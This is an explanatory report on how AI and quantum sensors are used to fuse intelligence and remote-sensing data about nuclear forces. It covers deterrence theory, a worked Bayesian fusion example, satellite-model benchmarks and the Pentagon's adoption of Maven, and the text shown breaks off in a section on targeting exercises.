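# AI and quantum technology in the intelligence fusion and remote sensing of nuclear-armed states

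## What does watching an opponent have to do with nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear-armed states watch one another's forces with satellites, radars, underwater microphones and intercepted radio signals. Militaries call the collection and analysis of this information intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). The sensors now produce more data than people can look at, so armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort the data and combine it into one picture. Governments also fund research on quantum devices that might measure what today's instruments miss. Both efforts matter to nuclear strategy because deterrence depends on some weapons surviving an attack, and many of them can survive only if the other side does not know where they are.

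### Deterrence and the weapons that survive

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. The threat is credible only if the victim could still carry it out after a first strike. Deterrence therefore depends less on the total arsenal than on the second-strike force, the nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike and retaliate.

States protect that force by hiding it, hardening it or multiplying it. The sea is the best hiding place, because a nuclear-powered submarine carrying nuclear ballistic missiles (an SSBN) can stay under water for months. On land, a heavy truck can carry a missile out of its garrison and park in a forest or a tunnel. A silo is a fixed concrete and steel shaft in the ground that satellites can easily photograph. Its strength protects the missile inside, since an attacker has to land a warhead very close to destroy it.

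Extra launchers help a nuclear force survive an attack because each one is another target, even if it is empty. China has built about 320 silos for one type of long-range missile. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites a US Defense Department assessment that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts the figure in the hundreds. The silos are easy to count from above, but it is harder to count the missiles inside, and an attacker who cannot tell which silos are full has to aim at all of them.

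Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command rather than its cities. The attacker needs locations that will still be correct when the warheads arrive. One good photograph is enough to locate a silo, but the attacker would have to track a submarine continuously, and submarines are designed to be as quiet as possible. The opponent can retaliate with any weapons the attack misses.

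Strategic stability consists of crisis stability, in which no state gains by striking first in a crisis, and arms-race stability, in which no state gains by racing to build arms. Kristensen and Korda show how a technology can damage crisis stability with the example of a missile that carries several independently aimed warheads. One such missile can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, so leaders who expect an attack come under pressure to fire before they lose them. Sensors that could reliably find trucks and submarines would put leaders under the same pressure to fire the weapons on board, which are now safe. Such sensors would also strain arms-race stability, because the obvious response to an opponent who finds launchers is to build more. Kristensen and Korda suggest that the wish to keep a secure second strike as opponents' offences and defences improve is perhaps the most important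 motive for nuclear modernisation in all nine nuclear-armed states.

Watching an opponent can protect a second-strike force as well as endanger it. A state whose weapons cannot hide can launch them on reports of an incoming attack, before it lands. This practice, called launch on warning, saves the missiles from destruction, but a false report could trigger a nuclear launch. The United States and Russia have insisted for decades that they need missiles on high alert for this reason, and they own nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert on ballistic missiles today. China appears to be moving towards launch on warning too, though it still affirms its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. According to the US Defense Department, Chinese infrared satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three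 to four minutes.

### The nine nuclear-armed states

Kristensen and Korda estimate that military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, of which the United States and Russia owned about 83 per cent. The table gives their figures and each state's main means of protecting its force.

| State | Warheads in stockpile | Make-up of the force |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 13 SSBNs; 324 intercontinental missile launchers, some in silos and some on trucks; bombers |
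| United States | 3,700 | 14 SSBNs, which carry about 970 of 1,770 deployed warheads; 400 missiles in silos; bombers; no mobile missiles on land |
| China | 620 | Six SSBNs; about 130 truck-mounted intercontinental launchers; some 320 new silos; most warheads in storage, apart from the missiles |
| France | 290 | Four SSBNs, which account for about 240 warheads; aircraft for the rest |
| United Kingdom | 225 | Four SSBNs and nothing else |
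| India | 190 | Land-based missiles and aircraft; perhaps one SSBN on occasional armed patrol |
| Pakistan | 170 | Land-based missiles and aircraft; warheads in separate storage; no missiles at sea yet |
| Israel | 90 | Land-based missiles, aircraft and probably cruise missiles on diesel-electric submarines; no official acknowledgement |
| North Korea | 60 | Land-based missiles; no operational missile submarine |

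Britain is the clearest example of a state that relies on concealment. It keeps one submarine at sea at all times, with about 40 warheads aboard. A surprise attack on its naval base could leave Britain with only those 40, on a submarine that is safe only while nobody knows where it is. The United States depends less on any one submarine because it has about a dozen in service, as well as missile silos and bombers. When a state stores its warheads apart from its missiles, an opponent can also look for the storage site and the convoy that leaves it in a crisis.

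All of these numbers are estimates that depend on the same kind of watching. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, 20 fewer than the SIPRI figure, although two researchers worked on both estimates.

### The sensors

Nuclear-armed states watch each other mainly with five types of sensor. Optical satellites take photographs, often sharp enough to tell one kind of vehicle from another, but they need daylight and a clear sky. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds images from the echoes of radio pulses it sends from a moving platform, so it works at night and through cloud. Infrared sensors detect heat, especially the exhaust of a rising missile. Signals interception picks up radio, radar and data transmissions, which can reveal a transmitter's position even when nobody can decipher the message. Sonar finds objects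 under water by listening for sounds such as a submarine's machinery, or by sending out a pulse and timing the echo. It uses sound because light and most radio waves fade within a short distance in seawater, which also hides submerged submarines from nearly all satellites. All five are forms of remote sensing, the measurement of objects from a distance, except when signals interception is used to read a message rather than locate its sender.

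### From sensor to order

The chain from a sensor to a leader's order has six steps: collection, processing, fusion, assessment, decision and order. Suppose a missile truck leaves its base at night, and a radar satellite passing overhead collects echoes. Processing turns the echoes into an image and marks the objects in it. Computer vision, which is AI that detects, labels or tracks objects in images and video, might mark one as a vehicle about as long as a launcher. Fusion combines evidence from several sources into one estimate of what each object is, where it is and what it is doing. Here the sources might be the radar image, a photograph of an open garage taken that afternoon and a burst of radio traffic from the same valley.

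Assessment is the work of interpreting the estimate. A truck on a routine exercise can look identical to the first truck of a regiment dispersing for war. A commander or head of government then decides whether to do nothing, raise the alert level, telephone the other capital or, at worst, attack, and an order conveys that decision to the forces. Mistakes at one step can carry through to later ones. If a logging truck is mislabelled as a missile launcher and nobody records how uncertain the label was, the decision-maker may be told that it is a launcher. Some software now covers several of these steps, including the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled software for combining intelligence and managing targets.

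ISR covers the chain from collection to assessment. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the systems that warn leaders, inform their decisions and carry their orders. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) lists its five functions as situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. Situation monitoring is also ISR, so the two overlap. ISR hands over to NC3 roughly where a finding goes to the people who command nuclear forces, but missile warning belongs to both, because an infrared satellite is both an ISR sensor and the front end of NC3.

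The overlap extends to conventional war. By some estimates, the American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system consists of more than 200 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Saltini and colleagues report that most of them support both nuclear and conventional missions.

### One picture, several uses

A depot near Asipovichy in Belarus shows how the same images can serve different purposes. Russia and Belarus have repeatedly claimed that Russian nuclear weapons are in the country. Kristensen and Korda consider this depot the most likely location, based on satellite images, other photographs and leaked intelligence. By the end of 2025 it had gained a rail transfer site, several layers of fencing and pads for air defences, but no public image proves that a warhead is there. An arms-control analyst can use the pictures to test the two governments' claims. A warning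 officer would search them for convoys leaving the gate, and a military planner could use them to get coordinates for a conventional strike.

In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases with conventional weapons. In Kristensen and Korda's assessment, those bases have nuclear missions. Both governments took care to keep the fighting conventional. Specialists call this mixing of nuclear and conventional forces entanglement. It is dangerous because an opponent cannot easily tell whether an action is conventional or nuclear. A state that blinds a satellite to protect its tanks may also cut off the other side's warning of a nuclear attack. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Washington research institute CNAS, treats the entanglement of AI-enabled conventional systems with nuclear risks as a separate category from AI inside NC3 and AI's effect on the nuclear balance.

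Arms control now depends more on each state's own sensors. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, which also ended the two sides' official data declarations under it. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen that November. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

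### AI, quantum sensors and quantum computers

Discussions of new military technology often run these together, though they do different jobs. AI processes data. Quantum sensors collect it. Quantum computers calculate.

SIPRI's (2024) background paper on nuclear weapons defines AI as an umbrella term for computing methods that let machines perform tasks such as recognising patterns, processing language and drawing conclusions. Older systems follow rules that programmers wrote, while machine learning extracts statistical patterns from large sets of examples and applies them to new data. A quantum sensor uses quantum states of atoms or light to measure magnetic fields, gravity, time or motion. A quantum computer processes quantum states but does not detect anything, and it is faster than ordinary computers only on certain problems.

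In a submarine hunt, a quantum sensor might measure tiny changes in the magnetic field over the sea. AI running on ordinary chips might then try to separate the disturbance caused by a steel hull from those caused by waves and rock. This would not require a quantum computer. Progress in quantum sensing, AI or quantum computing is therefore poor evidence of progress in the others.

### Informing leaders and deciding to launch

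The AI discussed here informs leaders rather than deciding whether to launch. SIPRI traces rule-based AI in nuclear command systems back to the Cold War. In missile warning, such software identifies a launch and its trajectory, then passes the result to human operators for validation. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, likewise describes existing American warning systems as semi-automated and expects newer AI to change how they process, verify and present information.

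Every nuclear-armed state keeps its NC3 systems secret, so it is uncertain how far newer AI has already entered them. Kristensen and Korda write that analysts assume its main role is in support work, such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, rather than in launch authority, targeting or crisis decisions. Saltini and colleagues expect it to matter most in strategic warning and decision support, which bear more directly on the president's decisions. They also cite General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who called AI central to modernising NC3 while insisting that human judgement would remain the final authority on nuclear use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* states that integration is under way and that the safety and security frameworks to manage it do not yet exist.

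AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if humans control the launch order. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could do so by amplifying blind spots in human thinking, speeding up escalation and overloading decision-makers with information during a crisis. Their argument is mainly about human psychology, so it applies to any AI that informs a leader's decision, including software with no connection to the launch controls.

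## Why is AI used to fuse intelligence, and how does it work?

Intelligence agencies use AI mainly because their sensors collect far more than people can examine. One analyst would need an estimated 85 years to review a single day of imagery from Maxar, an American company that sells satellite photographs to governments. Maxar's chief technology officer gave that estimate in 2022, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The Pentagon's own drones and satellites collect far more than Maxar's.

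Maxar says it collects more than 3.8 million square kilometres of high-resolution imagery a day. The estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to examine it all implies a pace of about 22 square kilometres an hour, at 2,000 hours a year, which is believable for someone looking for single vehicles. But the estimate is based on studying every image with equal care, and Maxar also sells software that does this work. An analyst who checks only known bases has much less to look at, so the estimate is most relevant to searches for objects that could be anywhere, such as a missile truck that has left its garrison.

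Computers can keep up with this volume. *geo-eval-harness* (Lehmann, Robinson et al., 2026) estimated how long image models would take to outline the buildings in one million square kilometres on one graphics processor. The most accurate model would need about 10.6 days, and a slightly less accurate one would need 1.8 days. At those rates, between 7 and 40 processors could keep up with everything Maxar collects. Computing power is not the obstacle to finding camouflaged launchers, although that task is harder than outlining buildings.

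Analysts also lose time assembling data. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced the Maven Smart System, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. This figure is his recollection, not a measurement, and he helped build the system meant to fix the problem. CSIS attributes the problem to sensors with incompatible formats and to separate terminals, from which analysts sometimes had to collect printouts. Fixing it requires data integration, which means bringing data of different formats and owners into one system where people can search and compare them. Much of that is ordinary database work that doesn't need AI.

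The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its data could triple within five to ten years. AI also adds to the volume of material. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025), then the agency's director, spoke of using AI to sift "the millions of detects we get a day". Nobody can read that many detections, so software has to compare them, discard most of them and combine the rest.

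### From raw data to one picture

Before software can compare images, radar echoes and intercepted signals, it has to give them shared coordinates and times. Maxar's *RAPID OPERATIONAL GEOINT*, a sales data sheet, claims that with the company's method 90 per cent of points should fall within 3 metres of their true position. Radar images are hard to align because radar measures distance from the antenna, so the top of a tree can appear nearer to the satellite than its trunk and cover a truck parked beside it. Errors in time do as much damage as errors in position. If a truck moves between an afternoon photograph and a night-time radar pass, the software may count it twice, or merge it with another truck that has since parked in the same place.

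An object detector takes an aligned image and draws boxes around the objects it finds, giving each box a label and a score. Developers train it on images in which people have already marked the objects. It can miss an object, mark one that is not there or give a real object the wrong label. A score of 0.9 cannot be read as a 90% chance of being right unless someone has checked the detector's scores against known cases. How specific a label must be depends on its use. Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at NGA, points out in *Sensing the Threat* that an analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank, whereas targeting may require telling a Russian T-72 from a T-90. Such fine distinctions require many labelled images, and the labels go out of date when the opponent modifies the vehicle.

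Change detection compares a new image with a baseline, a record of how the place normally looks, and lists the differences. The baseline can also describe activity, such as how many trucks usually stand outside a garrison on a weekday. NGA calls this pattern-of-life analysis and hopes to use it to anticipate events. Change detection can flag a vehicle that no detector has a label for, because it can find something new without identifying it. But it also flags snow, long shadows and harvested fields, and it can miss slow changes, since a gradual build-up becomes part of the baseline.

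Tracking software links separate detections into the path of one object. It uses the time and place of each detection to predict where the object could have gone, then picks the best match among later detections. When two similar trucks meet at a junction, the software may swap their identities. Gaps between images make such errors more likely, because the area a truck could have reached grows with the square of the time it has been out of sight. One satellite in low orbit can pass over a given spot about once a day, as Defense One (2025) explains, so tracking from space requires many satellites.

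Tipping and cueing uses one sensor's detection and the schedules of the available sensors to direct another sensor to the same place. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes a common sequence in which radar satellites search wide areas in any weather, and optical satellites then photograph whatever looks suspicious to determine whether it is a launcher, a supply truck or a decoy. Maxar's chief product officer foresees a similar arrangement in Defense One's *Who tells satellites where to take pictures?* (2024), with changes in coarse images triggering passes by sharper satellites. Whitworth reported that a simplified tool had cut the time to write a request for satellite images from 60 minutes to five. But every false tip uses up a pass that could have gone elsewhere, and if the first sensor misses a launcher, no other satellite will photograph it unless somebody has another reason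 to look there.

Software can then combine the sources in two main ways. A single neural network can process the radar image and the photograph together and produce one set of detections. It can learn patterns that appear only when both images are present, but it needs matching pairs for training and may do badly when cloud obscures the photograph. Alternatively, each sensor can have its own detector, and a separate calculation combines their results into a probability. This lets engineers add a sensor without retraining everything and lets analysts check how much each source contributed, but the probability is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it.

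Language models let analysts question the combined data in ordinary sentences. Given a question and the stored detections and reports, a model produces a summary or a further search. *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that language models should coordinate the work by calling specialised satellite-image models as tools. CSIS reports that a former technology chief of Maven at NGA told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can absorb thousands of detections and find patterns over time. But a fluent summary can leave out how uncertain a detection was. Monitoring a missile brigade requires counting objects, locating them and telling similar targets apart. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 115 models relevant to radar images in *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* and concluded that researchers have not sufficiently tested how reliably radar-specific language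 models perform these tasks.

Some of this processing can happen on board the satellite, which then sends down a short list of detections instead of every image. This saves time and radio capacity. Pierson calls on-board processing a strategic requirement, partly because it could keep working when an opponent disrupts communications. For comparison, on one NGA contract Maxar delivered computer-generated detections of aircraft, ships, vehicles and railcars within hours of taking the images, but a truck can travel a long way in that time. On-board processing has a drawback. If the satellite sends down only the word "launcher" and a position, nobody on the ground can check the detection against the image.

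### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the chance of getting the evidence if a launcher is there, divided by the chance of getting it if no launcher is there. If a radar detector flags 90 per cent of launchers and 1 per cent of empty places, each flag has a likelihood ratio of 90.

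Suppose a map divides a country into a million cells and 100 of them hold a launcher, so any one cell has a 1 in 10,000 chance of holding one. All the numbers here are illustrative. The radar detector works as just described. The optical detector flags 80 per cent of launchers and 1.6 per cent of empty cells, a ratio of 50. A suspicious radio signal comes from 60 per cent of launcher cells and 3 per cent of empty ones, a ratio of 20.

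| Evidence so far | Launcher cells that remain | Empty cells that remain | Chance that a remaining cell holds a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Radar flag | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Radar and optical flags | 72 | 160 | 31% |
| Radar and optical flags, and a signal | 43 | 5 | 90% |

More than 99 per cent of the cells that the radar flag picks out on its own are empty, because empty cells are so common. After all three cues are applied, nine out of ten remaining cells hold a launcher. The simplest argument for fusion is that three sources, each too weak to act on alone, can provide strong evidence together.

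Requiring all three cues gives certainty about the remaining cells but misses 57 of the 100 launchers. Good fusion software therefore lowers the odds for a cell when one cue is missing, rather than discarding it. A cell with radar and optical flags but no signal would still have about a 16 per cent chance of containing a launcher. The software also has to distinguish a clear photograph of an empty clearing, which is evidence against a launcher, from a photograph of cloud, which is not evidence either way.

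The starting probability matters as much as the sensors. If only 10 of the million cells held launchers, the same three cues would give a probability of 47 per cent instead of 90. An analyst has to estimate the starting probability from what is known about the opponent's forces and habits, and two analysts' estimates could reasonably differ by a factor of ten.

### When the cues share an error

The calculation multiplies the three ratios, which is correct only if the cues are independent among cells with a launcher and, separately, among cells without one. In cells without a launcher, a false radar flag must not make a false optical or signals flag more likely. In cells with a launcher, detection by one sensor must not change the chance of detection by another. Real sensors often break this rule because the same object can fool several of them.

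If a logging truck as long as a missile launcher is parked in a forest clearing, the radar detector flags it because of its length, and the optical detector may well flag it for the same reason. If the optical detector wrongly flags 40 per cent of the empty cells that the radar has wrongly flagged, rather than 1.6 per cent, the likelihood ratio of the optical flag is 2 (80 divided by 40), but the software still uses 50. After all three cues, about 120 empty cells then remain instead of 5, and the true chance of a launcher is 26 per cent, although the screen still shows 90 per cent.

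The signal can fail in the same way. Direction-finding often gives only a rough area, so an analyst may assign a transmission to this cell because the radar has already flagged something there. The signal then adds almost no evidence, and the true chance stays near 2 per cent. Yet the file now contains three reports that agree, which will naturally seem convincing to a reader who does not know how they were produced.

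A radar experiment shows how easily models can learn the same fault. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks to identify 40 types of vehicle in synthetic aperture radar images, then repeated the training and testing with the vehicle blanked out of every image. A network given only the background still named the right vehicle 63.3 per cent of the time, against 2.5 per cent for random guessing, because it had learned where the researchers had parked each vehicle. A second network, which others had pretrained on radar images instead of ordinary photographs, relied on the background even more and scored 67.5 per cent. Shaya did not test whether the two networks made their mistakes on the same images, but if two models have both learned to rely on the background, their agreement is weak evidence of what the vehicle is.

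Engineers can reduce the problem by testing the sensors together on the same sites and measuring how often they are wrong at the same time. They can also record the origin of every report so the software does not count one observation twice. Combining sensors that measure different things helps too, since a logging truck shaped like a launcher is unlikely to use the same military radio. Joint error rates remain hard to measure for nuclear forces because testers have few confirmed sightings of launchers in the field to compare against.

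### Does combining sensors work in tests?

Published tests suggest that combining radar images with photographs usually improves object detection moderately. *M4-SAR* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) assembled 112,174 pairs of radar and optical satellite images with nearly a million marked objects. It scored detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects, drawing boxes around them accurately and avoiding false alarms. The paper's own fusion method scored 61.4, compared with 56.3 for the best detector that used only photographs and 48.5 for the best that used only radar. But one of the nine fusion methods tested scored 55.7, slightly below the best photograph-only detector.

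The objects in this test were bridges, harbours, oil tanks, playgrounds, airports and wind turbines. Wang and colleagues left out things that move, such as ships, because the two satellites took their images up to ten days apart. The sharpest photographs had pixels 10 metres wide, so a missile truck 20 metres long would have filled about two of them. The photographs had at most 10 per cent cloud cover, so the test shows little about overcast days, when radar should be most useful. *Towards Robust Optical-SAR Object Detection under Missing Modalities* (2025) deals with bad weather more directly, but one of its two datasets consists of pictures of oil tanks with artificial fog added, and has only 200 image pairs for testing.

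Surveys of larger models support the same conclusion. *Foundation Models in Remote Sensing* (2026) compared models on the 11 satellite datasets in PANGAEA and found that those developed with several kinds of sensor data ranked highest on nearly all tasks. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra sensors, because such models can also differ in design and amount of training data. *Towards Consistent Geospatial Representations* (2026) explains that flood mapping allows a cleaner test, because researchers can run the same model on radar, optical images or both.

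### Foundation models for satellite data

A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on broad data and users then adapt to many tasks. Developers can train one on unlabelled satellite images, which are plentiful, so users need fewer labelled examples to adapt it. This appeals to intelligence agencies, which have few labelled images of an opponent's newest launcher. Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEarth Foundations*, describe a Google model that merges data from many sources into one compact description of each place on land. The model consistently outperformed the other methods they tested on a varied set of mapping tasks. The published descriptions are annual, so they are better suited to mapping crops and forests than to finding a truck.

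Lehmann and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison so far, with 100 models and 20 datasets. In 14 of the datasets, a model had to mark the area covered by each kind of object or surface. The score was the overlap between the marked and true areas, as a percentage of the total area they covered together. Models trained on ordinary photographs from the web did as well as models trained on satellite images when the test images were sharp and in colour, and one of the web-trained models performed best on average. Satellite models did better where the images included infrared and other bands that ordinary cameras do not record. *GEO-Bench-2* (Simumba, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same pattern a year earlier.

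The models performed worst on radar images. On one flood dataset, the best score was 88.8 with optical and infrared bands and 81.2 with radar. On two datasets of very high-resolution radar images, the kind most relevant to finding vehicles, the best scores were only 41.3 and 34.5. These scores reflect differences in the tasks as well as the sensors, but they show that a model can rank first on a radar test and still get most of the area wrong. Chen and colleagues attribute the limited size of radar-specific models to a shortage of labelled radar data, and found that radar-specific language models had no significant advantage over models trained on a mixture of sensors.

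It is hard to tell which AI model for satellite images is best. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, audited 152 papers and found 401 different benchmarks. In 252 cases, at least two papers reported a score for the same model on the same test by the same general method. The scores agreed closely in most of these cases but differed by five points or more in 47, and one model scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another. *Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models* (2026) adds that foundation models do not consistently beat ordinary models trained for a single task. A military buyer would have to test candidate models on its own images.

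### From test images to missile launchers

Recognising vehicles by radar is the published task closest to finding a mobile launcher. For decades researchers used MSTAR, a US military dataset of ten vehicle types on open ground. Networks now score about 99 per cent on it. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), by Chinese researchers, introduced a harder dataset of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings, from bare soil to woodland and city streets. Shaya trained a network on the two simple settings and tested it on the three cluttered ones. Accuracy was 96.8 per cent on new images from the simple settings and 22.8 per cent on the cluttered ones. With the background removed, accuracy in the cluttered settings rose to 30.8 per cent, so the background had caused some of the errors.

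The viewing angle had a similar effect. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest one in the training data, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Shaya also tested training data that included most vehicles at a given angle but lacked a few, as a real military library might. At the widest gap, the network, which had no option to label an image "unknown", misidentified 89.5 per cent of the images of the missing vehicles as vehicles it had been trained on at that angle. For fusion, a likelihood ratio of 90 measured where the training images were taken could therefore be far lower elsewhere.

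Even this dataset is easier than real military conditions. Drones collected the images from 120 to 400 metres up, in dry weather, with details as small as 12 to 15 centimetres. The researchers parked the vehicles apart and could not label some that were heavily hidden. Nobody was trying to conceal the vehicles, whereas a missile crew may use nets, tunnels and decoys. Every test image also contains a vehicle, so the scores measure how well a network identifies a vehicle that somebody has already found. They do not include a false-alarm rate for empty ground, which makes up nearly all of a real search area.

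Classified systems may do considerably better, because governments have sharper images and can pay for labels. NGA has planned to spend more than $700 million on labelling data. It says Maven's models have improved to match or exceed human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but gives no test scores. By May 2025 it had accredited two models under its new quality standard, according to Whitworth.

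Pierson argues that computer vision is already mature and that institutions are the main obstacle, since American analysts still scan much imagery by hand. Shaya largely addresses a different task, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Pierson's argument is based on detecting change and tracking objects over time, which a machine can do usefully without identifying exactly what an object is. Shaya's networks failed to identify vehicles in unfamiliar conditions. The evidence is therefore stronger for using AI to decide where an analyst should look than for trusting its labels. Shaya proposes a safeguard that doesn't require a better network. Because the radar's viewing angle is always known, the software can refer an image to a person whenever the library has no similar view of a candidate vehicle.

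## What shows that the United States is using AI this way?

The United States openly uses AI to combine intelligence and choose conventional targets, and has done so in a war. There is much less evidence that its nuclear systems use AI for the same work, and most of it consists of plans. Judging these claims requires a way to rank evidence, because governments advertise some military systems and hide others.

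### Five kinds of evidence

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Observed use | An outsider watches the system in an exercise, or investigators trace its part in a strike | Whether it works as well elsewhere |
| Official statement | A general tells a legislature that forces use the system | Whether the speaker exaggerates or leaves out failures |
| Budget or contract | A defence ministry buys licences for the software | Whether anyone uses what the ministry bought |
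| Technical paper | Engineers at a military university publish a launcher detector | Whether the armed forces adopted it |
| Inference from motive | A state would benefit from faster warning, so analysts assume it is building it | Whether the system exists at all |

The table lists evidence from strongest to weakest, but detail can change the order. A contract that names a product and the units receiving it may be stronger evidence than a general's remark that AI is the future. A statement in the future tense, such as "we will use AI," is evidence only of a plan. An official who admits a weakness is usually more believable than one who announces a success.

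The scale ranks evidence that a state uses a system. It does not measure how well the system works, and public evidence on that is usually poorer. Because of secrecy, a lack of evidence does not prove that a state has no such system.

### Project Maven from 2017 to 2026

Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, launched Project Maven in 2017 because drones were recording video faster than analysts could watch it. Pierson describes its first task as finding and labeling vehicles and equipment in that footage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the original team had about 45 people, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Google was an early supplier. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter against the project, as Pigman recounts in *AI at war* (2026), and Google let its contract expire. Palantir, an American data integration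 company, became the main contractor.

In 2022 the Pentagon split the programme between two offices, and the name Maven now covers two products. NGA Maven analyses imagery. The Maven Smart System (MSS), which Palantir built, adds other kinds of intelligence and puts everything on one map, as Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) explains. Officials and journalists often say only "Maven", which makes their figures hard to compare.

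The contracts are good evidence of how MSS spread. In *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, Albon (2024) reported a five-year deal to extend MSS to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as nuclear deterrence. In May 2025 the Army bought another $795 million of licences. That month, the maximum the Pentagon may spend under Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion, though actual spending may be lower.

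On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make MSS a program of record, a formally approved purchase with a place in the defence budget. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) gives the deadline as the end of the fiscal year in September. For 2027 the Pentagon has asked for $2.3 billion to pay for both MSS and a companion battle-management system called the Joint Fires Network. CSIS does not say how much of that sum is for each.

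The Pentagon has also been retiring older software. Its AI chief said that MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" data analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened MSS to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). A month later the Pentagon renamed Stanley's office the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America.

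The number of users has grown quickly. Whitworth, then NGA's director, reported 20,000 active users in May 2025, more than four times the number in March 2024. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. Palantir claims that the user base doubles every six months. At that rate, 20,000 users in May 2025 would become about 50,000 in January and 127,000 in September, which roughly matches Mazol's figures. But the figures may not all cover the same system, because Whitworth attributed the 20,000 to NGA Maven, while CSIS reports a similar number for MSS. An account shows only that someone has access. Mazol's list of recipients includes the National Guard Bureau, and many account holders may never handle a target.

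### What the Maven Smart System combines

Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed MSS data from 179 sources in 2024. CSIS takes this figure from the journalist Katrina Manson, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Not all of the sources are sensors. MSS can also show readiness reports from friendly units and social media posts.

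The Pentagon's public demonstrations show how a user moves from a detection to a strike. A computer-vision model finds a possible target in satellite or drone video, and MSS puts a yellow box around it. The user checks the label and selects the target. A recommendation algorithm then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same software. Stanley said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, and that people moved detections between them by hand.

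Language models are a more recent addition. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can ask for lists of targets of one type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. After an attack, the software can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that MSS can also search intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. Palantir documents reviewed by CSIS describe assistants that answer questions about uploaded files and a tool that helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies. These documents are weaker evidence than the spokesperson's statement because Palantir sells the software, and a 2023 Palantir demonstration showed features the company was still planning.

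According to Pigman, the AI company Anthropic's model Claude was still supplying these language functions in early April 2026. Anthropic had refused to allow "any lawful use" of Claude or to drop limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

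It is less clear how far MSS fuses intelligence in the strict sense. Aalok Mehta, who directs the AI centre at CSIS, described it to Pigman as "essentially an overlay". An overlay can show reports side by side without calculating how likely they are, taken together, to be right. CSIS describes no such calculation in MSS, so users may have to judge for themselves whether reports that agree share an error.

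### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

The best-known measure of MSS's performance comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024. An assessment that CSIS quotes found that about 20 people using MSS matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. Many in the US military regard that cell as the most efficient in its history. In May 2025 Whitworth said the corps had matched and even exceeded the cell's performance. Whitworth also said that in another exercise one unit had cut the time from detecting a target to attacking it from hours to minutes.

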